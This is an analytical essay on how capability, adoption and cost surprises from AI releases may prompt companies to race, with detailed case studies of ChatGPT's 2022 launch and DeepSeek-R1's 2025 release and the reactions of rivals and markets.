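# Capability surprises and adoption surprises as triggers of AI racing

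## What counts as a surprise, and what counts as racing

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each watches what the others release. Sometimes a release leads rivals to launch a product early, shorten its testing, or put more money into the next system. Researchers usually call this pattern an AI race, and the companies have worried about it too. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in its Charter that it was concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

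Developers may hurry after a rival's release because they have learned that a machine can already do something they had expected to see a year later, that the public wants such machines far more than anyone had supposed, or that somebody built one on a small budget. ChatGPT drew record use in late 2022 with a model that was barely new, while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, surprised people by its low cost, its openness and its origin. Calling both releases "breakthroughs" hides this difference in what rivals were reacting to.

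A model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn inputs, such as questions, into outputs, such as answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, which lets people compare models. An API (application programming interface) lets other companies' software send requests to a model on the developer's computers, usually for a fee per token (a short piece of text). A model has open weights if its developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download and run. The frontier is the set of most capable systems at a given time.

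Auditors need a more precise definition of the frontier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, includes any model that outperforms every model widely deployed for at least twelve months. Under either definition, a model can count as frontier without being more capable than the best existing model.

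### Whose expectations

A surprise is the gap between what a specific audience expected and what it then learned. If audience $a$ expected a quantity to be $E_a[q]$ and it turned out to be $q$, the surprise is $q - E_a[q]$. Because expectations differ between audiences, the same release can astonish investors and leave engineers unmoved. Suppose a laboratory publishes a technical report in December stating how cheaply it trained a model, and engineers at rival firms read it that week. In January the laboratory puts the model into a popular app, and fund managers hear about the cost for the first time. The January release greatly surprises the fund managers but hardly surprises the engineers.

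Three audiences matter for racing because each can change the pace of AI development. Developers follow benchmark scores and technical reports, test rivals' models themselves, and notice when customers leave. Investors watch prices, revenue, demand for chips, and anything else that bears on future profits. Governments watch military and security uses and track which country is ahead.

Investors seem to care who releases a model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares shares that are highly sensitive to AI with shares that are not, in short windows around model releases. The sensitive shares did better. In the three days around a release, their advantage was nearly four times as large for 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI as for 36 releases by other providers. Over a window from the release to five trading days later, it was less than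 twice as large. But these five companies also tend to build the stronger models, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the company's name from the effect of the model's capability.

The stakes can be far higher for governments. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the view that whoever first controls artificial general intelligence (AGI) gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. AGI here means a system at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They reject the conclusion that states should therefore race, but the view has official support. In 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. An official who holds this view has little reason to care about an app's weekly downloads.

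Expectations are harder to observe than outcomes. People outside a laboratory usually don't know what its managers thought a rival would do next, so a trend line has to stand in for their expectation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) offers a way to build one, though for a different purpose. The method is to calculate a rate of improvement from the benchmark scores and release dates of a company's latest frontier model and its immediate predecessor, then check whether the new model breaks the trend. The result depends on release dates, which companies choose and can postpone, and on benchmarks, which stop distinguishing between models once most of them score near the top.

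### Capability, adoption and cost

A capability surprise is news that a system can do more than the audience expected, or reached a capability sooner than they expected. "More" and "sooner" are two ways of measuring the same gap between expectation and result. If the best score on a benchmark rises by two points a month, a model that beats the trend by 20 points has arrived ten months early.

An adoption surprise is news that people use or pay for a system more than the audience expected. It doesn't have to contain any technical information.

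A cost surprise is news that a given capability was built or can be run for less than the audience expected. Outsiders rarely see either cost directly. They see an API price, which a company may set below cost to win customers. The price per token can also mislead about what users pay, because models differ greatly in how many tokens they use for an answer. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, therefore prefers to compare the cost of running the same set of evaluations on each model.

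One could add openness as a fourth kind of surprise and the developer's country as a fifth. The best argument for this comes from the bond market. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025. Long-term US Treasury yields fell by roughly a tenth of a percentage point around the median closed release and rose by about as much around the median release with open weights. He found that yield changes differed most by licence, and that neither the model's performance nor its distance from the frontier made a meaningful difference. He warns that the data are few, and a causal reading requires release dates to be unrelated to other news that moves yields.

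Even at face value, this result does not show that openness was the surprise. Companies such as Meta and Mistral routinely published weights in those years, and investors could expect them to do it again. The licence changes who the news affects. Once weights are public, any firm with rented chips can serve the model, so the rental cost limits the price and no single vendor sets it. That hurts companies selling similar models and helps companies that buy them. Even when a developer opens its weights unexpectedly, the news is still largely about what others will now have to pay for that capability.

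The developer's country also matters more to some audiences than to others. Among open releases, Björkegren found no meaningful difference in bond yields between Chinese and other developers, but lawmakers do draw that distinction. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill in the US Senate, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI from "foreign adversary" entities, with some exceptions, regardless of the model's capabilities or price. Taboga notes that Congress had not passed it as of August 2026. A developer's identity also shapes what people expected of it. If a laboratory that everyone thought was a year behind matches the leader, that is a capability surprise about the laboratory, because the leader learns that its lead is gone even though the frontier has not moved.

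### Holding the rest fixed

We can find out which kind of surprise drove a reaction by asking whether it would still have come if two of the three quantities had been at their expected levels. Some invented releases illustrate this. Rivals expect a laboratory's next model to score 60 on a broad benchmark where scores typically rise two points a month, to have 2 million weekly users after two months, and to cost $10 per million tokens to run. Two million is a small user base, since Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million people who use leading AI systems every week.

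| | Benchmark score | Weekly users | Running cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals expected | 60 | 2 million | $10 |
| Advanced model | 80 | 2 million | $10 |
| Popular model | 60 | 20 million | $10 |
| Cheap model | 60 | 2 million | $1 |
| Mixed model | 70 | 10 million | $2 |

The advanced model is ten months ahead of trend, but its use and cost are exactly what rivals expected. If rivals hurry after its release, they are reacting to what it can do, since they would have nothing to react to if its score were put back to 60.

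The popular model has ten times the expected users, but rival engineers learn nothing from it about what machines can do. A competitor that rushes out its own chatbot in response is trying to win customers. From the cheap model, rivals learn that someone can supply an ordinary capability at a tenth of the expected cost. They might cut prices or look for the method. An investor who has paid for data centres on the assumption that every answer needs a lot of computing may be more alarmed than the rivals.

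In each of these cases, the release was surprising in only one way. The mixed model is harder to classify because it is five months ahead and has five times the expected users at a fifth of the expected cost. Suppose a rival brings its own launch forward whenever it expects to lose more than 10 percent of its customers. It expects to lose 6 percent because of the better score alone, 5 percent because of the lower running cost, and 3 percent because of the popularity. The total is 14 percent, so the rival launches early. But no single surprise passes 10 percent, so the test returns "no" for all three, even though the release plainly caused the reaction. If each loss were 12 percent, the test would return "yes" for all three. Either way, no one can attribute the reaction to a single kind of surprise.

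A second difficulty is that the three quantities affect one another. Many people probably adopted the mixed model because it was good and cheap. If its score rose and its cost fell while its users stayed at 2 million, people would be ignoring a better and cheaper model, and it isn't obvious how rivals would interpret that.

Timing helps a little in telling whether a rival reacted to a capability surprise or an adoption surprise. Benchmark scores usually appear on the day of release and usage figures take weeks, so a rival that moved within two days was not responding to observed usage, although it may have been responding to a forecast of it. The test also does not show which kind of surprise generally provokes the stronger reaction. Ten months of progress and a tenfold rise in users can't be measured in the same unit, and a stronger reaction to one may only mean that it was the bigger surprise.

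### Racing and restraint

Racing means developing or releasing AI faster, and doing less safety work, because of what a rival has done or may do. A laboratory that finds a quicker training method and still runs all its safety tests has become more efficient, but it isn't racing because it hasn't cut safety work. A laboratory that dismisses safety researchers to save money, with no rival in mind, is careless but isn't racing either.

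*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how a race can reinforce itself. In a technological race, the largest reward goes to whoever finishes first. If one company cuts safety spending to move faster, its expected place improves and everyone else's worsens, which gives the others a reason to cut too. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier systems. The argument assumes at least a moderate advantage for the first mover, which Askell, Brundage and Hadfield concede may not exist. They also distinguish cooperating on safety from ending competition, since companies can maintain an acceptable level of safety work and still compete hard on research.

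Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a narrower definition, in which an actor races to AGI if the aim of getting there first primarily drives its decisions about AI development. On that definition, they could say in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way. The broader definition is more useful for studying surprises, because under it a single shortened test can count as racing.

Competition does not always reduce safety. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one comment was that market forces would lead firms to release models even when they knew large harms were probable. Another was that developers will want to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979, and the public backlash that would follow.

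Restraint, the opposite of racing, means developing or releasing AI more slowly than one could for the sake of safety, alone or together with rivals. Pacing is the form of restraint in which capability advances no faster than safety work, though some economists use the word for any speed below the maximum. Safety audits alone are neither restraint nor pacing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes this point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so a signatory can comply fully and still develop as fast as before.

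Askell and colleagues describe responsible development as testing a system while building it, assessing its effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon it. An outsider would recognise racing mostly by a developer's failure to do these things.

An earlier release date is the easiest sign of racing to see, provided the company had announced a later one, but a launch can also be early because the work went well. Shortened testing comes closest to the definition of racing, but establishing it usually takes inside knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) asserts, plausibly but without measurement, that companies often cut planned safety evaluations short when a competitor announces a breakthrough. A third sign is staff or computing power moving away from safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recall that OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, and press reports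 held that the team never received the fifth of the company's computing power that OpenAI had promised it. This was a cut in safety work, but it does not by itself show whether a rival's progress was the cause. Larger budgets are the weakest sign, since the money can also pay for safety research.

Only a laboratory game lets an observer directly see the choice to race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe option paid more immediately and moved them faster, but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Real companies don't label their decisions this way, so a claim that they are racing has to rest on several signs together, with dates that fit the rival's news.

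### Faster products, faster frontier

A company can race to release products without racing to train frontier models. For example, it might put an existing model into a search engine within weeks, after hurried testing. This counts as racing and may harm users, but it does not bring more capable systems closer.

It may even push them further off, because both kinds of work use the same chips. Gan divides a laboratory's computing power into shares for serving customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed in his scenario, capability research gets half, safety gets 5 percent and customers get the remaining 45 percent. If such a laboratory responded to the popular model by moving half of its capability research share to customers, their share would rise to 70 percent. Gan's model covers the period between an AI that automates machine learning engineering and one that surpasses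 human scientists in every field. With capability research at 25 percent throughout, that period lasts 22.1 months instead of 18. These figures are illustrative and do not measure any actual company, but the trade-off is real in the short run. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports that one frontier developer buys most of its computing power through multi-year commitments made well ahead of use. A company in that position cannot easily get more in the month a rival's app becomes popular.

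The trade-off weakens over a longer period. Gan assumes that the stock of chips grows at a fixed rate whatever customers do, but in practice revenue from customers attracts investment, and both pay for more chips. An adoption surprise could therefore start as a race between products and become a race at the frontier a year or two later, when the new data centres open.

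## ChatGPT: record use of a model that was barely new

OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web on 30 November 2022, free to anyone who opened an account. Google soon treated the release as an emergency, although it had already built a powerful chatbot and chosen not to release it. The episode is the standard example of one company's release hurrying the others, but it is a strange one because the companies that reacted already knew most of what the model could do.

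### The model and the chat window

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text how to continue a passage. OpenAI had released an earlier one, GPT-3, in May 2020 and rented it to other companies through its API. GPT-3 was capable but awkward to use, because it had learned to predict the next word rather than to do what a user asked. OpenAI acknowledged in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that people had to coax it with "carefully engineered text prompts".

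The company's remedy was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several answers from the model, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that the second predicts people would rank high. OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT. It made them the default on its API on 27 January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT, and said they had already been in beta there for more than a year.

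OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way, but on conversations. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a "sibling model to InstructGPT" and mentioned only slight differences in how it collected data. Trainers wrote dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT examples, converted to dialogue, and then had trainers rank alternative replies as before.

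ChatGPT was built on a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series that had already finished training in early 2022. OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before the week of ChatGPT's launch, according to AIwire (2022), but the name covered models that outsiders could already rent. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, under GPT-3.5. OpenAI announced text-davinci-003 on the Monday of launch week, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022). A programmer with an API account could therefore have had much the same ability two days before ChatGPT was released to the public.

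ChatGPT added a conversational interface to the existing model. It could take follow-up questions and admit mistakes, and people could try it for free without writing code. It also produced confident nonsense, as OpenAI warned in the same post. "We didn't want to oversell it as a big fundamental advance," said Liam Fedus, one of the scientists who worked on it, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, a March 2023 oral history in MIT Technology Review.

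### What OpenAI expected

Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a hit. "None of us were that enamored by it," Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Forbes (quoted in Willison, 2025). *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), published in Fortune, reports that the first outside testers were lukewarm because they didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried building expert chatbots for particular professions, ran short of suitable data, and returned to the general chatbot almost as a last resort.

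Two years after ChatGPT's launch, The Verge (2024) reported that the team behind it had regarded chatbots as a backwater with no successful precedent. Meta had just withdrawn Galactica, a bot that generated false research. Some of the team wanted to wait for GPT-4, a stronger model already in development. The New York Times, in *The Race to Dominate A.I.* (2023), also found that OpenAI's researchers were concentrating on more advanced technology and that the company called the chatbot a "low key research preview".

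An employee recalled that staff had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000 (quoted in Willison, 2023, apparently from Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel's reporting for The Atlantic). Brockman announced a million users within five days.

If every bettor expected at most 100,000 users, the surprise $q - E_a[q]$ was at least 900,000 users, and the outcome was at least ten times the expectation. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days and the bet allowed seven, so the ratio in users per day is about 14 (200,000 against roughly 14,300). The evidence is weak, since it rests on one unnamed employee's memory of an office bet. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a similar figure in January 2023 when he said, as Kahn reported, that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything".

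People outside OpenAI had no betting pool, so we have to use GPT-3's growth as a proxy for what they might have expected. Thompson (2022) reports in *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* that GPT-3 took two years to reach a million users. ChatGPT reached that number about 146 times as fast. The comparison exaggerates the surprise, because a free website should gain users faster than a paid service for programmers, but it is hard to believe that anyone expected so large a difference.

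The best-known figure for ChatGPT's growth is also the least reliable. In early February 2023, the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, two months after launch. Hu (2023) reported the estimate for Reuters in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, noting that TikTok had taken about nine months to reach 100 million users and Instagram two and a half years. UBS used traffic data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates how many people visit websites. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) describes the UBS note more fully and gives 123 million unique visitors for January, up 116 percent in a month, which implies about 57 million in December.

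Counts of unique visitors can overcount people, because someone with a phone and a laptop can count twice. Similarweb cautions in a post by Carr, *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, that its data include "estimations and extrapolations". In early 2023, Forbes' *The AI Era Begins Right Now* (2023) put the total at "5 million-plus", a twentieth of the UBS figure, though Forbes may have been counting something narrower, or counting earlier in January. OpenAI did not announce 100 million users until 6 November 2023, according to a timeline by Gergely Orosz in *Inside OpenAI*, and that was a weekly count, which can't confirm a monthly estimate for January. The record may well be real, but it rests on an outside estimate. ChatGPT's adoption was surprising with or without the record, since even 5 million users would have astonished people who had bet on 100,000 or fewer in the first week.

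### What the rivals already had

Neuron Makers, an unsigned history of the period, dates the first report of a "code red" at Google to The New York Times of 21 December 2022, three weeks after the launch. (OpenAI declared its own code red in December 2025.) By 25 January, Kahn had relayed further Times reporting that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had held meetings to redefine the company's AI strategy. Google planned to release 20 new AI products and demonstrate a chat interface for search within the year, and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

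None of this can have come from discovering that machines could converse. Google already had LaMDA, a chatbot that Kahn calls powerful, but had hesitated to release it for fear that misuse would damage the company's reputation. Popular Science recalled that one researcher had tried to argue that a Google chatbot was sentient. It also listed other systems that Google had shown off but not let the public try, including one that writes stories and one that turns a still image into a video.

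Google seems to have misjudged what people would want a chatbot for. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LaMDA and its predecessor Meena took on personas and were mostly for fun, rather than for functional tasks such as reworking code (interview summarized at TwinMind). But users wanted help, and *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that practical guidance, looking for information and writing accounted for nearly 80 percent of ChatGPT conversations. Much of that overlaps with what people type into a search engine. Search brought Google $120 billion in the first nine months of 2022, by Kahn's figures, and made up about 60 percent of its income. Because Google kept LaMDA in the laboratory, it could not have learned from the model that tens of millions of people might take such questions elsewhere.

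Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said the technology was not new. In late January he wrote that the public and the media were wrong to see ChatGPT as a unique breakthrough far ahead of everyone else. LeCun worked for a competitor and had reason to play down ChatGPT, but Fortune (2023) found that AI researchers generally agreed with him, and it attributed the difference to packaging and user experience.

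Microsoft had the least to learn about the model. It had worked with OpenAI since 2016 and had invested $1 billion in 2019 and a further $2 billion that became public only in January 2023. Altman had flown to Seattle several times to show Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, what OpenAI's models could do, and Microsoft already sold a programming assistant based on one of them. But Microsoft did learn something about search from ChatGPT's popularity. Its own search engine, Bing, had about 3 percent of the market and Google had more than 90. If people liked asking a chatbot questions, Bing had a new chance to compete with Google.

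People also came back to ChatGPT in growing numbers even though it made things up. Its traffic rose by 3.4 percent a day in January on Carr's figures, fast enough to double in three weeks. Before ChatGPT's release, two weeks of bad publicity over Galactica would have given any cautious manager reason to expect the public to punish a bot for such errors. A company that had held back a flawed chatbot to protect its reputation now had reason to think that users would forgive the flaws. This may have mattered more for restraint than the number of users did, although no published document from Google or Meta spells out that reasoning.

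### Whether usability is a capability

By the definition used here, ChatGPT was a capability surprise for people who opened the site and saw a machine do something they hadn't known a machine could do. A software engineer had it debug his code, and a food blogger got a recipe for healthy chocolate-chip cookies. For most people, an ability that comes out only after careful prompting through an API is effectively unavailable. Calling all this an adoption surprise can therefore seem to miss what first-time users felt.

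An experiment supports this view. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had people compare answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with answers from an InstructGPT model that had 1.3 billion. People preferred the smaller model's answers. If capability means what a person can get out of a system, tuning improved it more than a hundredfold increase in size did. But tuning brought no such gain on public language benchmarks, where Ouyang and colleagues reported minimal losses in performance, so someone who measured capability by benchmark would have seen almost no change.

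Both descriptions can be true, because surprise depends on the audience. Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI told MIT Technology Review, in a remark Willison quotes, that her colleagues worked on the models so much that "we forget how surprising they can be for the outside world sometimes". ChatGPT's capabilities surprised the public, people told their friends, and the resulting adoption surprised the laboratories. The capabilities may have surprised some executives too. A Google manager who had never used LaMDA could have learned from ChatGPT what his own engineers had known for a year. Nobody has shown how many such managers there were, or whether they were the ones who raised the alarm.

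For the people who build models, though, OpenAI's own case is evidence against the capability explanation. OpenAI's staff had had access to the model for months. They knew what the chat training had done and how the interface worked, so they could learn almost nothing from the launch about what ChatGPT could do. They were still astonished, and only the demand could have surprised them.

The testers' lukewarm response also counts against the usability argument, because they already had a chat interface and a model tuned for conversation. They may have used a weaker version than the one OpenAI released, which would make this weaker evidence. The difference on 30 November was that anyone could try it for free and show others the results. Schulman remembered screenshots of ChatGPT filling his Twitter feed in the days after the launch.

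If the same model had drawn only 100,000 users in its first week, as the highest bet predicted, Google would have faced a competent chatbot from a company of about 300 people, not obviously better than LaMDA and with too few users to threaten a search engine. A code red seems unlikely in that case. Rivals had been able to test instruction-tuned models since January 2022, when they became the default on OpenAI's API, but the reported alarm came only after ChatGPT became popular. The timing also fits, since Brockman's figure of one million users was public two weeks before the first report of a code red. It doesn't prove that adoption caused the alarm, because the three weeks between launch and that report were also long enough for Google to test the chatbot thoroughly and be impressed by it.

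Cost is easier to set aside. ChatGPT was free to users because OpenAI covered the computing cost, which Altman put at "single-digit cents" per interaction. By UBS's figure, ChatGPT had 13 million visitors a day in January, and one interaction each would have cost between $130,000 and $1.2 million a day. OpenAI had projected a loss of $544.5 million for 2022 on revenue of just under $30 million. These figures would have shown a rival that chatbots were popular and expensive to run.

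Rivals could also read ChatGPT's user numbers as a forecast of capability, since the company with the most conversations might soon have the best model. Analysts told Hu that the launch would give OpenAI a first-mover advantage, and heavy use was already supplying feedback for training the chatbot's responses. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield make some first-mover advantage a condition of their account of racing, and in early 2023 the uptake looked like evidence of one. This makes the adoption surprise more alarming to a developer, although the surprise was still about the number of users.

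### Which reactions were racing

Several developments followed ChatGPT's release within four months, but not all of them can be attributed to it, because some had been under way for years.

| What happened | How it is known | Under way before the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Google plans to accept more risk | Internal presentation and unnamed insiders, reported by The New York Times | No sign of it; Google had been holding LaMDA back |
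| Google releases the chatbot Bard | Public by 21 March 2023 | The technology was; the plan to release it is undated |
| Microsoft builds OpenAI's technology into Bing and Office | Public by 8 February 2023 | In part; Bing already had an image tool from OpenAI |
| Microsoft invests up to $10 billion more | Announced in January 2023 | OpenAI was already raising money, and Microsoft had invested before |
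| OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Public by 21 March 2023 | Yes; it was in development |

Only the first row records a company deciding to be less careful because of a rival. The evidence is fairly good, since reporters cited a document as well as people, but it is evidence of an intention. Whether Google then shortened any particular test of Bard can only be inferred from the dates. Google had long hesitated to release LaMDA, but it released Bard 111 days after ChatGPT came out, and Fortune reported that Pichai said Bard would make mistakes. Google had also been worried about its reputation, so some of the caution it gave up had protected Google more than anyone else.

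The case that Meta shortened its safety reviews is even weaker. Popular Science suggested that OpenAI's success might push Google and Meta to open more of their systems to the public. That was a sensible guess about pressure, but it does not establish that Meta shortened its reviews.

Microsoft moved fastest. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) reported on 8 February, 70 days after the launch, that OpenAI's technology was going into Office and Bing. This speed is weak evidence that Microsoft rushed, because it had been adding OpenAI's models to its products before ChatGPT existed. ChatGPT probably led Microsoft to release the Bing chatbot earlier and certainly gave it an audience. The public record doesn't show how much testing, if any, Microsoft gave up to release it when it did.

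The launch looks more like racing than most of what came after it. *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, an article written for the third anniversary, reports that some employees feared OpenAI was rushing out an unfinished product, and that Altman went ahead partly because he hoped to beat a competitor to market. According to the passage about the betting pool, many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't realise that the launch had happened. Forbes named image generators such as Stable Diffusion as another influence, reporting that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot in the autumn and took it up again as they were taking off. OpenAI may therefore have been responding to an adoption surprise when it launched ChatGPT, whose adoption then surprised Google.

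A former employee told Kahn a similar story about DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. The employee said the company had limited access to it for fear of misuse, then dropped the limits as soon as Midjourney and Stability AI released rival products. OpenAI replied that it had widened access only after careful testing gave it confidence in its safety systems. Outsiders can't settle which account is right, and the launch of ChatGPT is similarly hard to judge. Accounts from people who were there make it clear that the launch was hurried, but outsiders can only guess what safety work OpenAI would have done with more time.

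ChatGPT's popularity at first slowed OpenAI's work on frontier models. So many people were using it that OpenAI moved some of the load onto the supercomputer it used for training, and Forbes reported that long-term work on GPT-4 and other future models "took a back seat". This is the trade-off between serving customers and doing research in Gan's model. But less than two months after the launch, Microsoft announced its new investment, part of it in cloud computing.

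## DeepSeek-R1: a surprise about cost, openness and origin

Two years after ChatGPT, a Chinese company caused a similar commotion with a model it gave away. DeepSeek, an affiliate of a hedge fund, released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by 17 percent. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) puts the loss in market value at nearly $600 billion. Investors seemed to conclude that good AI needed far fewer chips than they had assumed. But the best-known figure behind that conclusion, a training cost of under $6 million, had already been public for a month.

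### How DeepSeek built R1

DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which it released in late December 2024. V3 is a mixture of experts, in which most of the parameters are divided among many small networks ("experts") and only a few of these process each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so it needs much less computing than its size suggests. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

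R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had released a reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, but hid the steps from users. DeepSeek showed them and published its training method.

In the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's researchers first describe an experimental version called R1-Zero. They gave V3 problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and each answer earned a reward $r_i$ for being correct and properly formatted. The training procedure then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

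$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training made answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about 1.7 for each correct answer and about −0.6 for each wrong one. R1-Zero's reasoning training needed no human examples of how to reason, whereas ChatGPT's training had relied on people to write and rank answers.

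R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during this training. It reached 86.7 percent when the researchers took the model's most common answer over several attempts. The model's answers grew longer, and it increasingly went back to check its own steps. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples, more reinforcement learning, and further training on ordinary tasks such as writing.

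DeepSeek-R1 was roughly as good as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek published scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 did better on six of them, according to *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, because companies tend to publish comparisons that favor their own models.

### The week before the fall

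DeepSeek released a free chatbot in the app stores on 10 January, ten days before R1. The chatbot ran on V3, according to Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). On 24 January, Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT* (2025) estimated that the app had more than a million downloads. By the morning of Monday 27 January, the estimate was 2.6 million, and more than 80 percent of those downloads had come in the previous seven days, according to Economy Middle East's *DeepSeek surpasses ChatGPT as top app in App Store, Google Play*.

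Over that weekend the app climbed from about 31st to first in Apple's US chart of free apps. Economy Middle East reports that it reached first place on Sunday, while Dawn and Sensor Tower's *DeepSeek Outpaces AI Competitors in DAU Growth* give the date as Monday.

V3's training cost was public throughout January, and R1's scores and prices were public from 20 January, but investors mostly waited to sell Nvidia's shares. Taboga notes that share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after adoption data and outside analyses had circulated. He measures from Friday's closing price to Monday's, so his figures cover a single day of trading, the first after the app's climb.

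The delay makes it unlikely that the technical news alone moved the market. Investors may have been reacting to DeepSeek's popularity, as Google had reacted to ChatGPT's, or the popularity may have led them to look at cost figures they had missed. The losses support the second explanation. Nvidia fell by 17.0 percent and an index of semiconductor companies by 9.1 percent, but Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, fell by only 2.1 percent. Alphabet, which owns Google, fell by 4.2 percent, Amazon was almost unchanged, and Meta rose by 1.9 percent. If investors had mainly feared that DeepSeek would take users from American chatbots, the companies behind those chatbots should have lost the most. A popular new chatbot would also need chips to run on, which by itself would help Nvidia.

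The download figures may also have made the technical claims more believable. A company can exaggerate in its own report, but by 27 January a great many people had tried the app. On 25 January, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology had also released work in which they trained a much smaller model using an approach similar to R1-Zero's. Mercer and colleagues report that its AIME score rose from 16.7 to 33.3 percent with only 8,000 training examples.

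So the adoption surprise probably spread the news of a cost surprise. But companies were reporting earnings in the same days, and Taboga doesn't claim to have isolated DeepSeek's effect. He also takes the timing of the reaction from market commentary. People who followed Chinese AI closely had little to react to. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* that they had been discussing the company for months and that only the hype was new.

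### What the cost figures count

DeepSeek calculated its headline cost for V3 by multiplying the number of chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. It later used the same method for R1. The company trained V3 on Nvidia H800s, which are GPUs (graphics processing units), the type of chip on which companies train most large models. Nvidia had designed the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls.

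| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating data to fine-tune R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

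The $294,000 covers only the step from V3 to R1, so computing for the two models together cost about $5.9 million. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says DeepSeek first disclosed the $294,000 figure in the revised version of its paper, published in September 2025, so it played no part in the market's fall. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the cost of the step from V3 to R1 at about $1 million.

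DeepSeek stated that V3's total excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. R1's total has no entry for trial runs with a smaller model on a different chip, the A100. Neither figure includes salaries. In *Written Testimony* to a US House committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen said that hundreds of experiments had preceded the final run, so it was unfair to compare DeepSeek's $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms need. He also said that the figure left out fine-tuning after the main run. That is slightly wrong for V3, whose total includes $10,000 for fine-tuning, but right for R1.

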